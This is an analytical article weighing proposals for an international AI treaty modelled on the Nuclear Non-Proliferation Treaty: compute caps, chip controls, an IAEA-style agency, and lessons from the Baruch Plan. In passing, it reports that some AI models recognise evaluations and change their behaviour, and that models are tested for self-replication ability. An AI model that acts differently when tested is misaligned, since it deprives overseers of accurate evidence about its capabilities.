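# Proposals for an AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

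## What the nuclear treaty does, and where the idea of copying it for AI came from

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to get them. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, counts 191 parties to it. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some politicians have proposed a similar treaty for artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that the most powerful AI systems could help people carry out attacks on a huge scale or could escape human control, and they see the NPT as a case where rival governments managed to limit a dangerous technology.

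Their proposals repeatedly call for regulation of AI by public authorities, public money for research into making it safe, and tracking of the most capable systems and the computers that run them. Whether the NPT is a suitable model for these demands depends on what it requires of states, and its requirements are narrower than its reputation suggests.

### The working articles

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles and sorts its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia, which took the Soviet Union's place. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Because the cutoff date is fixed, India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only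 by giving up its weapons. It has not joined, nor has Pakistan, which also built weapons, or Israel, which Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes as widely assumed to have an arsenal that it neither confirms nor denies.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states each promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain them. The second promise is weaker because it doesn't cover help to other nuclear-weapon states, so one of the five may lawfully help another design a warhead.

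Under Article II, all other members promise in turn not to accept nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Neither Article I nor Article II limits the number of weapons the five may hold. Article II also does not forbid the technology that leads up to a bomb, so a state may enrich uranium for a power station even though the same machines, run for longer, could produce material for a weapon.

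Article III exists because of that overlap. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, inspection and surveillance, on all the relevant nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever it carries them out. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation under this article. The article's second paragraph is less well known but matters more for some of the AI proposals. It bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use unless safeguards cover the material, so a state that wants to buy either must accept inspections.

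In return, the states that gave up the bomb received two promises, both of which have been disputed ever since. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections.

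Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must describe those events, but it alone judges them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iran has been debating the same step; Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A senior security official said in September 2026 that Iran had not yet decided, according to IANS's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on US behavior* (2026). In November, the state broadcaster Press TV was still reporting growing calls to reconsider membership, in *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026).

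The treaty is also very hard to change. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors at the time. The parties have accepted this partly because the text contains no technical limits that could go out of date. The original text guaranteed the treaty for only 25 years, but on 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

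### Who does what: the treaty and the IAEA

The IAEA is more than a decade older than the NPT, though people often speak of the two as one thing. Governments founded the agency in 1957 to spread the civilian uses of atomic energy and to ensure that its help was not used for military programmes. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, lists both functions. In its early years the agency applied safeguards to projects it had assisted, or where a state asked for them. The NPT made accepting safeguards a general duty for non-nuclear-weapon states.

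The IAEA is not a party to the treaty, but it checks whether states keep one group of the treaty's promises, under a separate agreement with each state. The agency counted 182 non-nuclear-weapon states that had brought such agreements into force by 3 May 2023, and four that had not. It also helps states share nuclear technology for peaceful uses under Article IV, including medicine, farming and power. Neither the treaty nor the agency provides for punishment, but if the IAEA's board finds a state in breach, it can report that state to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold the permanent seats and the vetoes.

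### The AI terms the proposals rely on

Most of the AI proposals treat computing power as the counterpart of uranium, so understanding them requires a few technical terms. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers automatically, using a great deal of data, to improve the outputs. Developers usually begin with a long stage on general data, called pre-training, followed by shorter post-training stages that fit the model to particular tasks.

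All of this takes compute, meaning processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. To compare clusters built from different chips, they convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 990 trillion arithmetic steps a second. At that speed, one H100 would need some 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that one of the draft treaties below sets for training, and a thousand would need about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because they never reach the rated speed. The proposals therefore cover large pools of chips rather than single computers. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is a practical target because it can be measured and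 only a small number of companies have enough of it.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its day. The models that qualify change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, and by July 2026 Fortune (2026) was using "frontier systems" for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and no developer has built it yet.

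The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Most leading American companies instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Whether to restrict open releases is disputed. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry, noted that Anthropic had not signed a statement praising open models that summer. According to Willison, the company responded by warning of misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, but denied that it had ever advocated a ban.

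### From an open letter to a draft treaty

The three demands appear together in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 22 March 2023. FLI is a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Its main request was for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify. If the companies would not do so quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

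The signatories then asked developers to work with policymakers on seven further things. In the letter's order these were:

- regulators devoted to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of compute
- watermarks and similar marks of origin, to expose synthetic content and trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm
- public funding for technical safety research
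- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

The three demands are the first, second and sixth items of a longer list. The signatories did not tie them to a treaty or refer to nuclear weapons in their argument. Their examples of technologies that society has held back came from biology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which gives organisms such as viruses new abilities.

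Others made the nuclear comparison within weeks. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an agency like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis thought this was a poor idea because the two technologies are so different.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself took up the comparison on 30 May 2023, just after many AI scientists and executives had endorsed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), the institute backed the statement and recommended international agreements "akin to" the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, to limit the spread of high-risk AI. It also recommended intergovernmental bodies akin to the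 IAEA. At the national level, it wanted licensing, with an audit before any large training run and official approval before release, on the pattern of American drug regulation. It proposed banning open publication of the most powerful systems unless they met strict safety requirements, and repeated the call for a pause.

This is the earliest of these texts to name the NPT as a model, but it omits two of the three demands: public funding for safety research and tracking compute. The same organisation had set out the demands in March and the treaty model in May, but had not combined them.

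FLI pointed out that governments created the IAEA and the NPT at the height of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had every reason to distrust each other. But both countries already had nuclear weapons by then, and the NPT let them keep them. The precedent is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate to keep a weapon from other countries, but much weaker evidence that they will forgo it themselves, which FLI's pause would have required of the leading AI countries.

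An open letter called "Urging an International AI Treaty" followed in the autumn, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its signatories proposed four components. Internationally agreed thresholds would limit the compute that anyone could use to train a model, and would fall over time as better algorithms got more out of the same compute. A joint safety laboratory would be modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Countries would get access to safe models through an interface, but not to the weights, so that they had less reason to race. A commission would monitor compliance. The press release, reposted as Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, cited nuclear non-proliferation as proof that humanity can unite against a global threat. The components loosely match all three demands, since thresholds require tracking,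 the laboratory would absorb research money and the commission is an authority of sorts. However, they owe little to the NPT, because none of them allows some states to have what it denies to others.

Treaty drafts came next. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted articles for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. By March 2025 there were enough proposals for a review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which also proposed a compute threshold above which developers would face audits. A network of national AI safety institutes with the power to halt work would oversee the audits.

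*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* matches the three demands most closely. It appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its preamble copies the NPT's opening formula word for word. The draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, because no existing body could take on the inspections for AI. Parties would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that the agency monitors. They could also make voluntary contributions to safety research.

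Even this is an imperfect fit, because research funding is optional in the draft, while compulsory dues fund the agency itself. The draft's central provision, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, is not among the three demands. Because that limit could become outdated, the draft departs from the NPT's rigid amendment rule. In an emergency, the agency's director could change the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The same five powers would have reserved seats on that council, but no veto and no exemption from the ban.

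None of these texts puts exactly the three demands into one treaty modelled on the NPT. The grouping summarises several proposals, and no single campaign or government backs it as a package. FLI's own requests have also changed. In a *Statement* (2026) by its president, Anthony Aguirre, issued in September during the UN General Assembly, the institute asked every country for licensing, liability that reaches company executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities and the exclusion of unsafe companies from its market. A country could enact most of that alone, and the list does not include a treaty. Others still cite the nuclear precedent. That same month, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that inspects chemical weapons, pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global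 risks that governments have handled before.

### An NPT for AI, an IAEA for AI, and a pause

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from three phrases that people use almost interchangeably.

An "NPT for AI" would set rules on who may have which technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, proposes the most exact version, a Secure Chips Agreement. States without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips. This resembles the second paragraph of the NPT's Article III, which makes nuclear supplies conditional on inspection. The agreement has no equivalent of Article II, in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, so a state with a certified system could buy chips and build whatever its regulators allowed.

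An "IAEA for AI" is an inspectorate, and it could be set up before a treaty of the first kind, just as the IAEA operated for its first decade without one. In Belfield's scheme, an International AI Agency would monitor national regulators and bring their rules into line. Other writers use the phrase for something much stronger. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an agency "similar to the IAEA" that would approve every new training run above a certain size, and suggests a threshold of a billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had passed that size in 2019, so the agency would have to review a great many applications. It would also have a power that the IAEA lacks, since the IAEA verifies what states do with nuclear material but does not decide whether a country may build a reactor.

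A pause or a ban stops the activity for everyone, beginning with whoever is ahead. The NPT did the reverse, so the nuclear analogy can mislead badly here. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker arguing for a treaty against superintelligence described the NPT as roughly a deal to let the nuclear states keep their weapons and stop the rest of the world from getting any. An AI treaty that copied it literally would let today's AI leaders carry on. The agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles and tests are the closer precedent for a halt. Fortune mentions experts who favour a deal of that type, with verification and restraint on both sides.

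Pauses and bans also differ in how they end. The pause proposed in March 2023 was to last at least six months. The statement against superintelligence signed in October 2025 by Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others calls for a prohibition with no fixed length. It would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, together with "strong public buy-in" (Fortune, 2025). The thirty-word statement doesn't specify who would judge when either condition had been met. Any government that adopted the prohibition would have to assign someone to do this and to check that nobody had started building superintelligence early.

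## Whether AI is enough like nuclear weapons for the comparison to guide policy

People who want an NPT or an IAEA for AI are arguing from analogy. Governments limited nuclear weapons in a certain way, AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that matter, and so governments could limit AI in much the same way. Campaigners seldom spell out which respects those are. The argument seems to need five premises:

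1. The danger from AI is comparable in scale to the danger from nuclear weapons.
2. Building a dangerous AI system takes a scarce physical input, as a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium.
3. Inspectors can tell dangerous uses from peaceful ones.
4. States control the developers.
5. The major powers share a view of the danger.

The scale of the danger gives governments a reason to act. A scarce input and a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses would let inspectors check what everyone is doing. Control over developers and a common view of the danger would allow governments to reach an agreement and keep it. Few proposals need all five conditions. A ban on all large training runs, for example, doesn't need to distinguish peaceful from dangerous uses, because it stops both.

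### The scale of the danger

Afina and Lewis, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House in June 2023, argued that nuclear weapons posed a quantifiable risk from early on because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown their effects. They saw "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a catastrophic or existential risk. They worried that talk of such a risk was drawing attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

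*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites findings from Britain's AI Security Institute that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience. The models also succeed more than 60% of the time on benchmark tasks that test whether a model could copy itself, though the paper adds that self-replication remains unlikely in the real world under current conditions. These results make large-scale misuse much more plausible. They don't show that AI could end civilisation, and the argument that it could is still about systems nobody has built.

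The contrast is also too sharp on the nuclear side. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study of the first attempts to control the atom, there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959. The United States did not test the far more powerful hydrogen bomb until 1952. When officials debated international control in 1946, the arms race had therefore barely begun, and the threat to humanity as a whole was a forecast, as it is for AI now. But those officials had already seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this one weakness of the analogy, because governments may have to decide what to do about a future technology before it has caused any visible horror.

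In his essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI with human-level abilities in every area would leave the nuclear powers vulnerable to each other's arsenals, but that it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. If he is right, some of the danger from AI comes from weapons that treaties already cover, and governments could reduce it by guarding pathogens and nuclear material better.

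### The scarce physical input

Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or uranium enriched above 90%, which leave traces that inspectors can detect. Afina and Lewis argued that AI is the opposite case because it is essentially software.

Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that this is true of the finished model but not of the process of making it. By his figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. That single training run would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI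 chips have between one and three.

This is a good answer to the complaint that AI is intangible, but a weaker one to the complaint that AI needs the scarce input only once. Every additional bomb takes more uranium or plutonium, but anyone who holds a trained model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that even Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing AI through compute, accept that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. Eoin Micheál McNamara, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, likewise expects many AI technologies to be easy to replicate once someone has borne the cost of inventing them.

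Belfield proposes controlling training runs, much as inspectors monitor enrichment plants. This works only as long as nobody publishes or steals the weights of a dangerous model. When he was writing in September 2024, no company had reached the level of security that would probably stop criminal gangs or its own staff from stealing the weights.

Scarcity may not last either. Physics sets a minimum for the material in a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. Belfield admits that his schemes would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. A scarce input also helps only if inspectors can count it, which is harder for chips than for uranium because chips aren't radioactive.

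### Telling dangerous uses from peaceful ones

Nuclear technology doesn't fit this premise perfectly. The American planners of 1946 hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could turn into a weapon. Experts at the time believed this was possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it isn't. Inspectors can, however, measure how enriched a uranium sample is and compare the result with what a power station needs.

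AI has no comparable scale for danger, as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a halt to superintelligence, conceded in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. He said that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous, whereas nuclear weapons have an obviously dangerous purpose that sets them apart from nuclear energy. For instance, a model that is good at finding software flaws is equally useful to people who repair them and people who exploit them.

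Rost argues that AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear technology. An inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them. Tests on an AI model can show that it has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models now recognise tests, with up to 80% accuracy in the research Rost cites, and adjust their behaviour. This weakens one of Belfield's main arguments, that evaluations will supply the missing evidence about how dangerous frontier models are, because a test that finds no dangerous ability is much less informative than one that finds one.

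Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so several have tied extra scrutiny to the amount of computation used in training. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard in 2024. This gives inspectors a number to check, but the amount of computation is only loosely related to harm.

Other researchers propose narrower restrictions. Scharre and Lamberth, whose work Hatz reviews, favour limits on specific, well-defined military capabilities. Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of missiles, and argues that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. This is a sensible research aim, but inspectors could not yet apply such a distinction.

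The overlap also makes any mistake more expensive. Scher compared AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The market for those chemicals was worth roughly $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. The ratio means little because he compared a market with a share valuation, but governments would clearly be restricting a far more valuable industry.

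### Who controls the developers

States funded and ran nuclear technology in its first decades, but private companies lead in AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. McNamara adds that during the Cold War, American military research often led and civilian industry adapted the results, whereas the armed forces now rely far more on civilian innovation. This reliance gives a government a strong motive to be lenient with its AI companies.

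An AI treaty could reach private developers because it would bind states, and states make law for the companies on their territory. The NPT already works this way, since the safeguards it requires cover uranium at a privately owned power station as well as uranium in a government laboratory. For the analogy to hold, governments need authority over developers but don't have to own them. Belfield estimates that governance of frontier AI can concentrate on between five and ten companies, which would limit the size of the task.

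Governments have so far used little of this authority. Rost notes that, as of early 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, could not demand access to a model or block its release. Private ownership also affects whose advice governments hear. The scientists who helped shape nuclear arms control mostly worked on state programmes, whereas McNamara finds that AI experts are closer to commercial interests. Politicians therefore have more reason to ask who gains from AI experts' warnings, even if they are correct.

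### Whether the powers see the same danger

Belfield responds to three criticisms of an IAEA for AI: that states disagree about the risk, that AI is intangible, and that the IAEA itself failed. The third criticism is the easiest to answer. He replies that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful, and even Afina and Lewis, who reject it as a model for AI, call its safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s.

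Disagreement about the risk from AI is a harder objection to dismiss. Afina and Lewis describe a deep fear of nuclear war as a main motive for both the IAEA and the NPT, and no fear of AI is as widely shared. Belfield answered in 2024 that the key states already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He expected summits, joint scientific reports and tests by government institutes to build on that agreement.

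Events since then have gone against that forecast. Rost records that the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that the United States withdrew from joint testing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an AI race, while China promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Agreement that AI matters for national security is also a weak basis for restraint, since it is equally a reason to race.

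The nuclear powers didn't begin with a shared view either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin seemed not to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and most American policymakers were not very worried because they expected to stay ahead for years. Both governments had the same evidence from Hiroshima, and their attempt to negotiate based on it is the main cautionary tale in the debate about AI.

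### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US State Department asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out what the United States should propose to the commission. The committee's consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. Their report, completed in March, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself.

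Countries could run power stations under the authority's licence. The authority would spread its own plants among those countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs at the end of a staged process, but the report set no date for it to stop making them. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first bombs, stresses in its account that the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

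President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch revised it to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. He also handed much of the mining and refining back to private industry. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that point. The Americans could therefore have collected the information and then abandoned the scheme, losing little.

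Baruch told the commission on 14 June, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would set its own penalties for violations. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so this was as one-sided as Baruch's offer. Historians think the Soviet government expected a refusal and wanted the publicity. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

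Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons for the Soviet refusal. Inspectors might have found targets for a preventive attack, and the United States and its allies dominated the UN bodies that would have run the scheme. The Soviet Union particularly objected to the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that its only two bargaining chips were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that it would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to proceed. After August 1945, Stalin had also committed himself fully to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

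Accounts that use the episode as a lesson for AI can leave out much of this. *The Path to AI Arms Control* says Baruch went to the UN to negotiate an agreement to carry out Acheson's plan. It omits Baruch's changes to the plan, and without them the Soviet refusal looks like simple obstinacy. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames the plan's failure on states' reluctance to surrender sovereignty, and finds more hope in the later SALT agreements on missiles.

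In a 2025 study for the American research organisation RAND, summarised by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that no rival will regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. A negotiator who accepts this will look for terms that rivals could regard as fair.

Zaidi and Dafoe are less hopeful about better terms. They call the failure of international control overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Any staged process favours one side at some point, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to the Soviet state. They think only very different circumstances could have saved international control, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides.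 Historians have had less evidence to work with on the Soviet side, but Gromyko's recollection supports Zaidi and Dafoe's view. On this evidence, an AI agreement seems to need fairer terms, but they might well not be enough.

To explain what changed between 1946 and 1968, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and each saw an interest in keeping the bomb from others. The dates fit, since talks began in earnest in 1965, when both had large arsenals. But China had tested its first bomb the previous October, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says the two governments formed a tacit partnership because they expected a wave of new nuclear states. Either explanation fits the timing, and a single case can't show how much each contributed.

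If mutual vulnerability is required, AI may not create it the way nuclear weapons do. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. They see no obvious plateau for AI, so the leading state might always expect to gain by going further. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could create the vulnerability deliberately. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power would threaten to attack the others' AI infrastructure to deter them from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

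Scher believes that anyone who builds a superintelligence is inherently vulnerable to it, because one with the wrong goals would kill its owners along with everyone else. If leaders accepted this, they could agree to forgo superintelligence more easily than the nuclear powers could have agreed to forgo the bomb, which gave its owner an advantage. Those who expect to control the superintelligence they build don't have this reason to stop.

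### What scholars use the comparison for

Many researchers make the nuclear comparison without looking for a treaty to copy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear technology or its history. She found them by searching two citation databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and by following up their references. She excluded works that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

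She sorted them into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a transformative technology.** Ord, for example, shows how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He infers that no developer should put off safety research in the hope of a long, secret lead at the end.
- **International security and strategy.** Stafford and colleagues model a technology race in which investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.
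- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a favourite model here, but most of the analyses also stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Wasil and colleagues would make AI developers demonstrate in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear regulators require of operators. Hatz finds this newer group quite optimistic.

Her central finding is that the comparison often helps even where the two technologies are not closely alike. It provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that no other body of strategic thought quite matches nuclear deterrence theory in richness. It also provides warnings, with the Baruch Plan as the leading example. Finally, it makes bold options respectable, because serious officials once proposed international ownership of the most powerful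 technology of their day.

Hatz's selection favours this result, because each of the 43 works had to draw lessons from nuclear history to be included. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) emphasises that the nuclear frame inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors, a drawback that her list of benefits leaves out.

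Afina and Lewis name some alternatives that the nuclear comparison can crowd out. They suggest releasing AI products in stages, after audits, much as American regulators handle medicines. An international panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would gather evidence, and a body like the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise its radio rules, could set standards.

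### How each premise holds up

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious and broad risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is risky but easy to obtain, he points to the governance of genetic engineering instead. A frontier model can move from the first category to the second if its weights leak.

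AI could plausibly cause harm on the scale of nuclear weapons, but this is unproven. The evidence that AI systems have dangerous skills is strong enough to justify mandatory testing and preparation, but it has not yet persuaded governments the way a destroyed city would.

The strongest part of the analogy for now is that training frontier AI models requires a scarce input, advanced chips, just as building nuclear weapons requires fissile material. This similarity does not extend to models that anyone can copy. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for those, because a small laboratory can grow more of a pathogen from a sample. That convention has no inspectorate, so it offers a model for a rule but not for verifying compliance.

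The Non-Proliferation Treaty's distinction between dangerous and peaceful uses doesn't work for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it covers substances that ordinary industry also needs. It forbids them for hostile purposes, allows legitimate production and lets one member demand an inspection of another. AI inspectors, however, have no test as reliable as identifying a chemical in a sample.

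The nuclear comparison holds for **state control of developers** because governments have the legal authority a treaty would need, though most of it is unused. Civil aviation is a better guide here than nuclear weapons, because private companies build and fly the aircraft while governments answer for their safety under international standards. Belfield cites a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation modelled on aviation, which would certify each country's regulation instead of inspecting individual companies. However, aviation has no non-proliferation treaty, so it offers little guidance on dealing with a government that wants the dangerous capability for itself.

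Countries don't share a view of the danger from AI, and without one they can't agree on a treaty, even if AI resembles nuclear weapons in other ways. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that non-proliferation combined with norms on use, which they call "NPT+", is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong precedent. They also warn that it may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The superpowers took about twenty years to start negotiating a nuclear non-proliferation treaty seriously, and by then they had built more than 10,000 warheads.

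## What containment would forbid

Containment means agreed limits that stop a dangerous technology from spreading or stop anyone from building it. It differs from confinement, in which a developer keeps a single AI system inside its test environment, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Governments are responsible for containment, and most of its rules apply to chips, companies and training runs, before there is a system to confine. A developer could therefore confine all its models perfectly and still break a containment treaty by training one larger than the treaty allows.

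The definition covers two quite different aims. One is to limit the technology's spread, letting some countries have it and keeping it from the rest, as the NPT does with nuclear weapons. The other is to keep anyone from building it. Four proposals are precise enough to show what these aims would mean in practice, and they differ on who must obey, what triggers the prohibition and what remains allowed.

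### Rationing advanced chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement limits spread by denying advanced chips to any country unless an international agency has certified its regulation. It covers only large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips. Few countries need to join, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and those five could impose the rule on everyone else. China would probably have the rule imposed on it, because Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies.

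Exporters would refuse to sell chips to an uncertified country, whatever their intended use, and would reconsider once it complied. Belfield would leave small-scale computing and non-AI computing mostly alone. He and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rule would affect few buyers. But he doesn't say how many chips count as a large quantity, which a national weather service, for example, would need to know.

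A caption in Belfield's paper describes the agreement as prohibiting "excessively risky AI training runs", but under his proposal national regulators would decide which runs are too risky, and they might eventually have to approve each frontier run in advance. An uncertified country could keep training on chips it already owned. Belfield argues that chips improve so quickly that a stockpile would soon lose its value. That is reasonable for a country that wants to compete at the frontier, but less convincing for one that would settle for a single dangerous model.

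### A ceiling on training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would require members to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, for both civilian and military purposes. Any state could join, and all members would have the same duties. Anyone developing or using a system between that level and a lower Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as outside audits and protection against theft. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they take.

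The words "possession and use" make this much stricter than a limit on new training runs. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the cap. A country that joined would have to switch off GPT-4 and every model of that size, and anyone who had downloaded the weights of such a model would have to delete them. Even OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, would pass the lower threshold and reach the regulated band, since Belfield estimates that it took between 10²¹ and 2×10²¹ FLOP. The draft has no exemption for medicine or other narrow uses.

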